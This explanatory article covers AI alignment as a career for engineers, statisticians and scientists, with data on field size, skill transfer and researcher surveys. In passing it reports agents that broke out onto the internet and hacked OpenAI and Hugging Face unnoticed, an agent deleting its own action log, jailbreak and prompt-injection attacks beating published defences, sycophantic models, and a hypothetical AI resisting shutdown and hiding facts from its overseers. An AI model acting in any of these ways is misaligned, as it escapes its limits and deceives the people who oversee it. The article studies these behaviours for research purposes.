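# Why technically skilled people overlook AI alignment as a place for their skills, and what outreach has done about it

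## What is AI alignment, and why does it recruit from other fields?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and the term also refers to research on that problem. The problem is hard because engineers train modern AI models instead of writing their behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of internal numbers until the model's output scores well on examples and tests, and only afterwards learn how the model behaves. A model with high scores may have learned what its developers wanted, or something else that happened to coincide with it during training. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, notes that researchers have not yet found a method that would guarantee good behaviour from an advanced system in conditions it has not met before. Tests find some faults, but a model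 that passes them may still have others.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, went onto the internet when they were not supposed to and did things there that nobody had approved. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes the OpenAI case, which went furthest. Swarms of agents worked together to hack OpenAI itself and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and software, without alerting any human. The agents were skilled enough to break into a real company, but their developer had not wanted them to. Ordinary security also failed, because agents that are supposed to stay off the internet should not be able to reach it. The case is therefore as much a problem for security engineers as for ML researchers (people who publish on or develop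 machine learning).

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from AI, and alignment is one part of it. Preventing the theft of a model, or drafting laws on who may sell one, is AI safety work but not alignment work. Capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful, as opposed to safer. It can be hard to separate from alignment work, because a technique that gets a model to follow instructions also makes it a better product. Both kinds of work happen at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

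### Where the field came from

The worry behind alignment is that AI could wipe out humanity, an idea that NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* traces to LessWrong, an online forum, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It first circulated in a small group, much of it on LessWrong, and Bostrom's book brought it to a larger public. Bostrom taught at Oxford, but most of the group worked outside universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem of their own. The founders of AI companies then took up the concern. Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015, partly in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021 as a more safety-focused lab, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety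 as much as they claim to?*. In 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the British government set up an institute to test frontier models. Non-profits grew up around the labs, and a few universities opened research groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The companies' commitment has fluctuated. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new "Superalignment" team in 2023 and dissolved the team within a year.

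Because of this history, AI alignment has no long-established university department to train people, so most of the people it could hire trained in other fields.

### How many people do the work

The most recent count of the whole AI safety field, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), puts technical work at about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one) and non-technical work, such as policy, governance and advocacy, at about 500. It doesn't count alignment separately, so the 600 also includes some neighbouring research.

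The author made a spreadsheet of 70 technical organisations, 67 of them still active, and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications. The author describes each estimate as ultimately an intuitive guess. The estimates for the active organisations add up to 604.

One reader thought the list left out dozens of organisations. The author replied that it included those the search had found, provided they focused on or contributed significantly to governance and advocacy or to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work). Another reader thought the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were oddly small. The author had counted only teams working full time on safety or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and agreed that many other staff might do some safety work. The spreadsheet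 also listed one organisation twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, which would make the total too high. A further reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and estimated that the current total might be 50 to 100 percent too low, which would put the number of people in technical safety between about 900 and 1,200.

The count is also a year old. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which draws on hiring documents its author collected that April, says that nobody has published a reasonably reliable headcount for 2026 and that somebody should. It calls a 2023 estimate the latest high-quality one, so it either considers the 2025 spreadsheet lower in quality or overlooks it. It also expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships (funded, fixed-term placements for newcomers to do research under a mentor) in 2026. If even a fair minority of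 them found jobs in the field, the 2025 figure is now well out of date.

The *State of AI* report, which two London investors publish every year, counted roughly 100 full-time safety researchers at the major labs in 2021 and about 300 in 2022, according to the Taipei Times (2022). The spreadsheet's author also estimated about 300 technical people for 2022, so the field seems to have doubled in three years. The analysis's figure of 21 percent annual growth since 2010 is less reliable because it assumes that every organisation has always had its present staff. For instance, it counts Google DeepMind's current 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. This overstates the early field's size and understates its growth.

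The best comparison for AI development comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. Its *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026. The estimate includes only people whose jobs need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to designing, training, fine-tuning, scaling or deploying AI systems, which excludes office workers who use a chatbot. CSET trained a classifier to identify these jobs in US job postings, then estimated the workforce from a dataset of employee profiles.

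The two figures give one technical safety researcher for roughly every 860 AI developers, or one for every 430 if the safety count is doubled, as its critics might do. The comparison is crude because the safety count covers organisations worldwide, while CSET looked only at the United States, and many of its 519,000 developers must be building systems, such as fraud detectors, that nobody expects to escape human control. Still, American employers posted 331,445 AI development jobs in 2025. That is about 900 a day, more than the total number of technical safety researchers in the spreadsheet.

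Inside the frontier labs the gap is narrower. The labs declined to give their own numbers, so a Bloomberg columnist, whose piece Mint carried in early 2026, asked the London business intelligence firm Glass.ai to make an estimate from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about one in thirty. Glass.ai counted broadly, including temporary fellows, outsiders who report bugs for a reward, and staff who try to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low, though none of them supplied another. Anthropic said that safety runs through all its key teams and that the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number.

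A small field does not necessarily need more people. According to the same column, a core team of roughly a dozen, at a company of about 4,000, did most of the DeepMind work on protein folding that led to a Nobel Prize. But alignment draws on engineering, mathematics, security and the experimental sciences, which take years to learn, and a field of around a thousand people cannot train all its own specialists. It is also particularly short of experienced people, even though its fellowships turn most applicants away, so it recruits from other fields. Field-building means enlarging and organising a research field through recruiting, training, funding and events. Outreach is the part of field-building that approaches people who are not yet in the field.

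### Four groups that "unaware" runs together

The simplest explanation for why so few skilled people work on alignment is that they are unaware of it, which can mean several things. A small experiment illustrates some of them. In May 2026 Jen, a former Google employee, asked technology workers who had just lost their jobs to consider AI safety in *A Plea to the Laid-off, from an ex-Googler*. Within 24 hours 27 people had booked a call with her, and she had spoken to about 11 of them when she wrote *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post*. She had expected people who already knew the subject and wanted directions, but she spent many of the calls explaining what AI safety was. Calls with eleven volunteers cannot show how common any attitude is.

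Some people have not heard of alignment. There must be fewer of them since September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. In *AISN #81*, the newsletter of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report a surge of public attention in the days that followed. But a software engineer would not learn from a headline about extinction that there is a research field with vacancies, and some people think "AI safety" means something else. Several of Jen's callers came from trust and safety, the departments that deal with abuse and harmful content on technology platforms. They took AI safety for an extension of their old job, so they had not yet heard of alignment. One gave the example of AI-generated material that accidentally contained something like a satanic symbol and drew people towards a cult.

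Others have heard that AI alignment researchers are trying to keep AI under control but do not know what the daily work is. Jen found this among technical people too. When she took a software engineer through her guide to the field, she saw that it held far too much for someone without context, and she concluded that tech industry job titles have no direct equivalents in AI safety.

Some people also know roughly what the work is but think it is for somebody else. A caller with a solid background in data science told Jen that this background did not automatically make them qualified. Such a person may be too modest, or may be right about the competition, since *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. The two cases look the same from the outside, and encouragement helps only people who are too modest.

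Finally, some people know the arguments and disagree. Some think the danger is overblown, as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in his widely read 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Some object to the priorities. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reports that some researchers say AI already exploits the workers who train it, entrenches bias and concentrates power in a few corporations, and that talk of extinction distracts from these harms. Others accept the danger but build more powerful systems anyway, reasoning that a rival will if they don't. Explaining alignment again will not persuade these people, since they already understand it. But NDTV Profit describes AI safety as a coalition of camps, and some of its researchers care only about whether a model does what it is supposed to do, which an engineer who rejects the extinction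 argument can still find a good problem to work on.

### The kinds of outreach

Field-builders have tried several ways of reaching these people.

- Writers and researchers make the case in public, in essays, books, talks and open letters.
- Individuals approach other individuals, through one-to-one conversations, student groups or direct appeals like Jen's.
- Researchers restate alignment problems in the vocabulary of another discipline, so that a statistician or a security engineer can recognise them as familiar.
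- Organisations such as BlueDot run introductory courses.
- Career advisers match people to openings and point out the less obvious ones, as 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* does for research managers, executives and support staff.
- Fellowships place newcomers with a mentor; Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, compares the projects on offer at four of them, MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp.
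- Some newer programmes take people in mid-career, and Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists among them a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and an Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders.

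## Which technical skills does alignment work use, and how well do they transfer?

Until about 2020, people who worked on alignment had little to experiment on. They reasoned about how future AI systems might go wrong, which suited mathematicians and philosophers. Large language models then gave them something to test, and testing uses many more kinds of skills than theory does.

### Jones's case for engineers

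Andy Jones of Anthropic described this change in November 2021, in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*. The year before, OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that did surprisingly well at a wide range of tasks. Jones thought it plausible that GPT-3, though not itself the danger, already had some of the faults people feared in later systems, and that fixing them there would help to fix them later. If so, safety researchers could run experiments. But experiments on a model of that size need custom software, which Jones said could run to hundreds of thousands or millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had learned to manage such projects.

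Jones described an older kind of laboratory in which researchers wrote rough prototypes and handed them to engineers to clean up. He suspected that engineers who expected this arrangement avoided engineering jobs and applied for research posts instead, where employers judged them on things they were worse at. With large models, even the prototype needs serious engineering, because a simple script that one person writes in an afternoon no longer achieves much. Engineers are therefore involved from the start of an experiment, and Jones reported that the distinction between the two jobs was disappearing at every industrial lab he knew.

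He backed this up with anecdotes. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. Some of Anthropic's purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves, the graphs that show how a model improves during training, while one of its purest researchers spent a week rewriting the protocol that lets programs on different machines call each other. The new hire who had most excited his colleagues was an engineer who built academic computing clusters as a hobby.

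Jones also gave readers a test, which was whether they could write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major ML library with a few weeks' work. One such library is PyTorch, which many researchers use to build their models. The proof would be a substantial pull request, a proposed code change that the library's maintainers review before accepting. He chose this test because it was close to his and his colleagues' daily work. He did not require ML experience. Every engineer then at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before joining AI safety and was easy to get on with, and Jones treated everything else, from distributed systems to reading ML papers, as a bonus. When he met people in person, he also asked for their thoughts on AI and the future, and wanted a nuanced answer.

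The post was a job advertisement, so it is good evidence of what one employer wanted in 2021 but weaker evidence about the whole field. Some readers doubted parts of it. One was surprised to hear of a shortage of engineers, since most people at the effective altruism meetups in Boston and the Bay Area seemed to be software engineers. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many early alignment researchers came out of it.) Jones gave three reasons for the shortage: engineers did not know about the work, they lacked experience with numerical and distributed systems, and Anthropic wanted only "very, very good" ones. Outreach can quickly tell engineers about the work, but it can do little to help them meet Anthropic's hiring standard.

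Another reader pointed out that newcomers need to spend a long time with the library before they can think of a worthwhile change to it, and suggested that labs publish a hard toy problem instead. Anthropic eventually published one, though for different reasons.

### What AI-written code has changed

An AI agent can now write a pull request in minutes, so having produced one is much weaker evidence of a person's skill than it was in 2021. PyTorch (2026) reports that AI writes many of the pull requests the project receives. Its developers still want a human to read and take responsibility for every line, keep unreviewed AI code out of the main codebase, and say their main shortage is human reviewers.

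Hugging Face has the same trouble with Transformers, its widely used library of language models. According to Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise*, more than a hundred of the library's issues and pull requests see activity each day, and most of the agents' contributions are incomplete or incorrect, though they tend to cluster around real problems. In *Contribute to 🤗 Transformers*, Hugging Face therefore asks first-time contributors not to use coding agents for now, and warns that maintainers will probably close anything that looks agent-written without reading it.

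This makes it harder for an unknown person to get noticed. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang (2026), who has spent much of his career helping outsiders get their changes into PyTorch, now advises maintainers to give a stranger one chance and then no more free attention. He admits that this is hard on people trying to start a career through open source. He also thinks there has never been a better time to learn an unfamiliar codebase, since an agent will answer any number of questions about it.

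Employers have also lost a way to tell candidates apart. Since early 2024, Anthropic has given applicants for performance engineering, the work of making models train and run faster, a take-home test in which they speed up a program on a simulated chip. Over 1,000 people have completed it, and dozens of them now work there. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, by Hume, who designed the test, reports that Claude Opus 4 produced a better solution than almost every human did in the four hours allowed. Hume then started the test from the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and cut the limit to two hours, but Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result in that time. His third version consists of puzzles in a small, unusual programming language, which he chose because models would have seen little like it in training. He regrets that it no longer resembles the job. He released the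 original test as a public challenge because, as of January 2026, the best human with unlimited time was still well ahead of Claude. Stronger models have come out since.

The skill behind Jones's test has kept more of its value than the test has. Hume's engineers still debug hard problems, design systems, work out how to verify that they are correct, and simplify the code that Claude writes. AI-written code also creates infrastructure work. As the number of code changes merged each day at Anthropic grew more than tenfold, the system that stores and combines them became the company's biggest development bottleneck, and its engineers spent five months moving to a new one. All this favours people who already have judgement about large systems, but may not help juniors, whose tasks are the easiest to hand to an agent.

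### Six backgrounds and where they fit

Software and infrastructure engineers now do much of their alignment work on tools that test models at scale. In Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025, one AI model plays the user and simulates the tools in an invented workplace, a second model is the one under test, and a third scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. In the first trial, Anthropic's researchers ran 111 scenarios against 14 models. Engineers have to run all those conversations at once, recover when a connection drops, and store every transcript so that another team can repeat the test, which is ordinary backend engineering. An engineer new to this work has to learn how training shapes a model's behaviour and how an experiment can mislead even when the code has no bugs.

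Statisticians are useful because ML researchers often skip the statistics. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, and found that only 16 percent came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer to 5 of 100 prompts and another to 9 of 100. Chance could easily explain the difference, which is 4 percentage points with a standard error of about 3.6. To tell a true rate of 5 percent from one of 9 percent with the usual reliability, a researcher needs more than 600 prompts for each model. Statisticians new to the field still have to learn its particular problems. A model may have seen the test questions in training, and the prompts in a benchmark are rarely a random sample of any larger population.

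Security specialists habitually assume that the attacker knows about the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues applied this assumption in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) to twelve published defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a web page or an email take over an AI agent. Attacks had almost never succeeded in most of the original papers' tests, but attacks designed for each defence beat most of the twelve more than 90 percent of the time. Since agents broke out onto the internet in the summer of 2026, the work has also included containing a model as one would contain an untrustworthy employee who has a password. Security engineers have to get used to weaknesses that are spread through billions of numbers, so there may be no line of code to patch, and to defences that may stop an attack at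 first and fail on the hundredth identical attempt.

Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists work on questions such as how a person could check the work of a system that knows more than they do. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human judges. A known flaw is that a dishonest debater can split a false claim into many small steps so that finding the wrong one would take an infeasible amount of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that one player breaks the claim into steps and the other must assign each a probability. They proved that under certain conditions an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as the opponent uses. Complexity theorists will know this kind of argument well, but they will be less used to asking whether a trained model behaves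 anything like the ideal player in the proof, which a proof cannot settle.

Neuroscientists and physicists tend to go into interpretability. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the group of internal signals that stood for Texas with the group for California, the model answered Sacramento. Neuroscientists use the same logic when they stimulate part of an animal's brain to see what changes, but in a model they can record everything and repeat the trial exactly. Lindsey and colleagues' method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Physics contributes ideas about how systems with many parts change abruptly. Hoogland and colleagues used some of these ideas in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in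 Transformers* (2025) to divide a small model's training into distinct stages, many of which coincided with changes in what the model could do. People from both fields usually know the mathematics already, but they often need to become better programmers and to learn how easily a neat explanation of a model's internals can turn out to be wrong.

Psychologists and specialists in human-computer interaction study how people respond to models' answers, which matters because developers train models partly on people's ratings of those answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving or harming someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering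 model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more. A developer who trains on such ratings will get more flattery. Running that study took skill at designing experiments on people, which few ML researchers have. A psychologist who takes up this work has to learn how ratings are used in training, and enough programming to collect thousands of answers from a model.

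### From infrastructure to a first contribution

A first contribution to alignment can require little ML, as an invented example illustrates. An engineer has spent eight years running container clusters for a payments company and has never trained a model. (A container is a package that runs a program in isolation from the rest of the machine.) She comes across an evaluation in which researchers gave an AI agent a difficult task and checked whether it would delete the log of its own actions. They ran the agent 200 times, each time in a fresh container, and it deleted the log in 34 runs, or 17 percent.

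She installs the open-source framework behind the evaluation, such as Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute maintains. She needs to understand that the model produces text, that a program turns some of this text into commands inside the container and returns the results, and that the model can behave differently each time from the same starting point. An AI assistant can take her through the code in a few evenings. Then she reads the logs, as she would for any cluster she had just inherited.

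Thirty runs ended with exit code 137, so she knows the operating system killed the process, most likely because the container ran out of memory. The researchers' scoring script checks only for a deleted log, so it counted all thirty as good behaviour. Without them, the rate of log deletion is 34 out of 170, or 20 percent. The thirty are unlikely to be a random sample, because long runs use the most memory, and a run is often long because the agent is in difficulty, which is when it has most reason to tamper with the log. If the agent would have deleted the log in half of them, the true rate is 49 out of 200, or about 25 percent. The researchers know far more about models than she does, but they could easily have missed this.

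Now she has to get someone to listen. Her finding is the kind of contribution that Hugging Face says people can still make where agents fall short. She tracks down the exact cause, writes a short script that reproduces it with a low memory limit, and writes a fix of a few lines that reports killed runs separately and repeats them with more memory. She describes the problem to the maintainers and waits for them to agree before sending any code. If they follow a rule like PyTorch's, she may use an agent to write the fix, but she must have read every line and should answer the reviewers' questions herself.

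She could not yet have designed the evaluation or said whether the agent had noticed it was being tested, and one good bug report is not enough to get hired. Jones thought that an engineer comfortable with multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability needs the equivalent of a few months' full-time study before a lack of ML knowledge stops being the main obstacle to a job as an ML engineer. He expected a longer and less predictable path for engineers without the mathematics. Research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing and how to scope them, takes even longer to develop.

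### The pivot penalty

Jones and Hume wrote about people Anthropic had hired, so their evidence comes from people who switched successfully. Hume's evidence is still useful. He deliberately kept deep learning out of his test because most performance engineers had not worked on it and could learn it on the job. The best scorer in his first batch soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch, and several of the team's strongest engineers joined straight from their undergraduate degrees. But Anthropic hired only dozens of more than 1,000 candidates, so his evidence shows only that the best people can transfer. Their new work was also close to their old work, and much of it was capabilities work.

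*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) offers a broader test across science as a whole. It uses more than 25 million papers from 1970 to 2020 and more than 1.7 million US patents to examine how the impact of researchers' work changes when they move away from what they have done before.

They measured the distance of a move by the journals that a researcher cites. Let u be the list of how often the researcher's recent papers cited each journal, and v the same list for the new paper. The size of the pivot is

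pivot = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The pivot is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists, which give each journal's share of the references in a researcher's past work and in the new paper. It is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them. If a researcher's past references went 80 percent to journal A and 20 percent to journal B, a new paper that splits its references evenly between the two has a pivot of about 0.14. For patents, the team used technology classes instead of journals.

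Hill and colleagues counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the 5 percent most cited in its field and year. Of the papers from 2020, 7.4 percent of those with the smallest pivots were high-impact, compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest. The share also fell steeply across the pivot sizes in between. This decline appeared in nearly every field, among junior and senior researchers, and with and without new collaborators, and it had grown over the five decades.

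The team found the penalty both when an event pushed researchers out of an area, such as the retraction of a paper they had relied on, and when one pulled them into a new area, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. This suggests that the penalty doesn't arise only because the people who move are those whose work was already going badly.

The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version of the paper, praised the data and the breadth of the framework, but its anonymous reviewer thought that the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result, and that fields might have been a better basis for the measure than journals. The last objection matters for alignment because a security researcher who begins to publish at ML conferences will cite new venues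 and so appear to have made a large pivot, even if they are still working on how to break into systems.

The pattern may be weaker in a field as young as alignment, because newcomers may have less to catch up on. Hill and colleagues found support for the idea that people who change fields lose out because their expertise, reputation and contacts are tied to their old community. Almost everyone in alignment came from another field, so established researchers there should have less of an advantage. AI as a whole also moves quickly. According to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), research in five areas of AI no longer builds its impact mainly through slow accumulation, and ideas spread and recombine fast. However, that conclusion is based on patterns of citation and collaboration, and the paper does not compare newcomers with established researchers.

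COVID-19 research is the best available comparison, and it is discouraging. Nobody was an expert on the disease in January 2020, the research moved faster than almost any before it, and scientists came in from every discipline. Papers about COVID-19 were highly cited, but those by scientists who had moved furthest from their earlier work did worse. The disease was new, but research on it relied on virology and epidemiology. Much of alignment similarly relies on ML, so people from outside ML start behind those who know it, even when the questions are new. The penalty for changing fields is probably smaller in alignment than in an old discipline, but it is unlikely to be zero.

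How well skills transfer may also depend on when people move. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied all 171,347 applications to the doctoral programmes of one large American university between 2013 and 2023. Of the applicants, 38.5 percent wanted to enter a different field from that of their last degree. Among applicants with similar records, these switchers were on average 5.3 percent less likely to get in (0.8 percentage points, on a base rate of 15 percent), which is about the effect of a grade average 0.06 points lower. Those who enrolled also took longer to graduate. But they published about as much as their classmates and were cited about as often, without the citation penalty that Hill and colleagues found among working scientists. They were no more likely than their classmates to produce exceptional work. *Beginner's Charm*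 (2025) reports that teams with many beginners are associated with more disruptive science, but a beginner is not the same as an experienced person who changes field.

Citations also leave out much of what newcomers do in alignment. The engineer who repaired the scoring script would not appear in any of these datasets, and she avoided most of the penalty by choosing a problem close to her old job. A statistician who checks other people's evaluations can avoid it the same way. A physicist who wants to propose a new theory of how models learn is making the kind of move for which Hill and colleagues found a large penalty, and would do well to work with an insider. Xiang and colleagues found a hint of this in the applications they studied. When one of the recommenders already published in the target field, the penalty for switching fell by roughly three quarters, although that result was statistically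 significant on only two of their three measures of distance.

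## What do researchers know about alignment, and why do few see a place in it?

Studies of career changes cover only people who changed careers, so they don't explain why most people with useful skills never consider alignment. The evidence about those people's reasons comes from a few surveys and one large set of interviews. Nearly all the respondents were ML researchers, who are easy to find because they publish at a few conferences. Some of the best evidence dates from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI became a widely discussed subject.

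### Who has heard of alignment

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates picked 92 of them at random from the 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading ML conferences, and added five on recommendation. Eighty-three agreed to share their transcripts, which Gates put online as *Interviews*. Most of the 97 were at universities, 87 were men, the median age was 30, and 38 were doctoral students. The sample could still be biased by self-selection, because researchers who thought the subject silly could decline.

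In early 2022, Gates asked them whether they had heard of AI safety and AI alignment. Seventy-six percent had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment, even though alignment researchers present their work at the same conferences. Senior researchers were more likely to know the word "alignment", and computer vision researchers were the least likely to have heard of AI safety.

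A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), asked how well people knew the field's ideas. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 answers, a response rate of about 10 percent. Most of those he approached had written papers for NeurIPS. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers at the Cambridge fellowship where he did the project. Respondents rated their knowledge of eight terms on a five-point scale: never heard of it, heard of it, know a little, know a fair amount, know it well. Four terms came from reviews of the safety literature and four from Stanford's ML courses, and each set ranged from general to specialised.

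| Term | What it means | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways for people to supervise AI systems that are becoming more capable than they are | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main goal | 63% |
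| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed and had longer to think | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Procedures by which a computer learns from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A basic method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training examples | 43% |
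| Markov random fields | A way to describe many variables when each depends directly only on its neighbours | 41% |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but this is wrong. According to the body of the paper, 21 percent is the share who knew the idea well or a fair amount. About 16 percent more knew a little. The remaining 63 percent in the table combines people who had never heard of it with people who had only heard of it, so the share who had at least come across the name must be above 37 percent and may be much higher.

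Respondents' gaps in safety vocabulary look less dramatic beside their gaps in ML vocabulary. Roughly two in five barely knew empirical risk minimisation, which is close to a textbook definition of what most of ML does, and more knew the alignment problem than knew this term. Researchers are specialists and often don't know the terms used in neighbouring fields. The safety researchers in Field's survey knew less than the others about the harder ML terms. Engineers, statisticians and security specialists also don't need all of the safety vocabulary to work on alignment. None of their experimental work requires an opinion on coherent extrapolated volition.

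The interviews and the survey together suggest that awareness of alignment has spread. In Gates's sample, 59 percent had not heard of alignment. In Field's, at most 33 percent had never heard of the alignment problem, because that figure also includes people who had heard only the name. Field's sample included a few safety researchers, but too few to account for the difference.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

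Field thinks that much scepticism about AI risk comes more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. To test this, he had the language model Claude extract objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, then turned the most common ones into nine statements for people to agree or disagree with.

Respondents who thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. Those who expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, which he calls the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. Respondents who hoped for AGI soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 on the statement about turning AIs off, compared with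 1.8 for those who hoped it would never arrive.

Respondents did not divide neatly into these two clusters of opinion, though. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. That position is sensible, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, and someone who holds it might be willing to work on safety.

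Knowledge and concern are weakly linked. People who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Field also found that 15 percent of the people who knew of scalable oversight agreed that we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

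However, about 25 people knew scalable oversight, so 15 percent of them is about four. Some of the 25 were safety researchers, who learn the vocabulary at work and whose average answer on turning AIs off was close to "strongly disagree". Field's occupation percentages fit whole numbers of people only if 86 answered that question, eight of them safety researchers. If all eight were among the 25, the share among the other 17 would be about 24 percent. That would still be lower than 41 percent, but with so few people the gap could easily be chance.

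The correlation also doesn't show which came first. Reading about alignment may make people worry, or worried people may read about it. Gates's interviews suggest that not knowing about the field does little to stop people from accepting its main argument. Of the 57 interviewees who had not heard of alignment, 30 called the argument for it valid at some point in the conversation, a share only somewhat lower than among those who had heard of it. Similarly, in Field's own data, 51 percent agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, although 63 percent knew next to nothing about the term for that idea.

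Field also ran an experiment that bears on the direction of cause. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short passages:

- an account of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which mostly concerns other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid story about the near future
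- a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction and served as the comparison

Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Their ratings moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They liked some passages better than others, but no passage clearly changed more minds than the WIRED article did.

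Field takes this as a sign that the two views are settled and that people may be defensive about them. But the experiment may simply have been too small. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so it could detect only a large effect. The passages also took less than five minutes to read, which is little time to change an opinion about the future of technology. Still, if unfamiliarity were the main reason for scepticism, a clear page by Russell should have had some effect, and Field's paper offers no other evidence that information changes minds.

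Gates's conversations lasted about ten times as long, and the researchers reported more change. At the end of July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 interviewees and got 82 replies. Of those who replied, 42 (51 percent) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 percent) said it had caused them to take a new action at work. There was no comparison group, the answers were only yes or no, and some people may have said yes out of politeness to someone who had listened to them for an hour. A lasting effect also need not mean more concern. Interviewees who had never called the alignment argument valid reported a lasting effect more often (about 60 percent) than those who had (45 percent).

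### Accepting the argument and declining the work

Each interview included two arguments, which Gates usually explained with an imaginary AI chief executive. The first was the alignment problem. The AI's owners tell it to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, but nobody knows how to turn such instructions into exact mathematical goals. The second, which Gates called instrumental incentives, was that the AI would try to avoid being shut down even though nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it can't reach its goal if it is switched off. It needs people's approval, which they give based on a one-page memo, so it leaves unfavourable facts out of the memo.

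Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, Gates counted 55 who called it valid at any point. This count is generous, because interviewees often said different things at different times.

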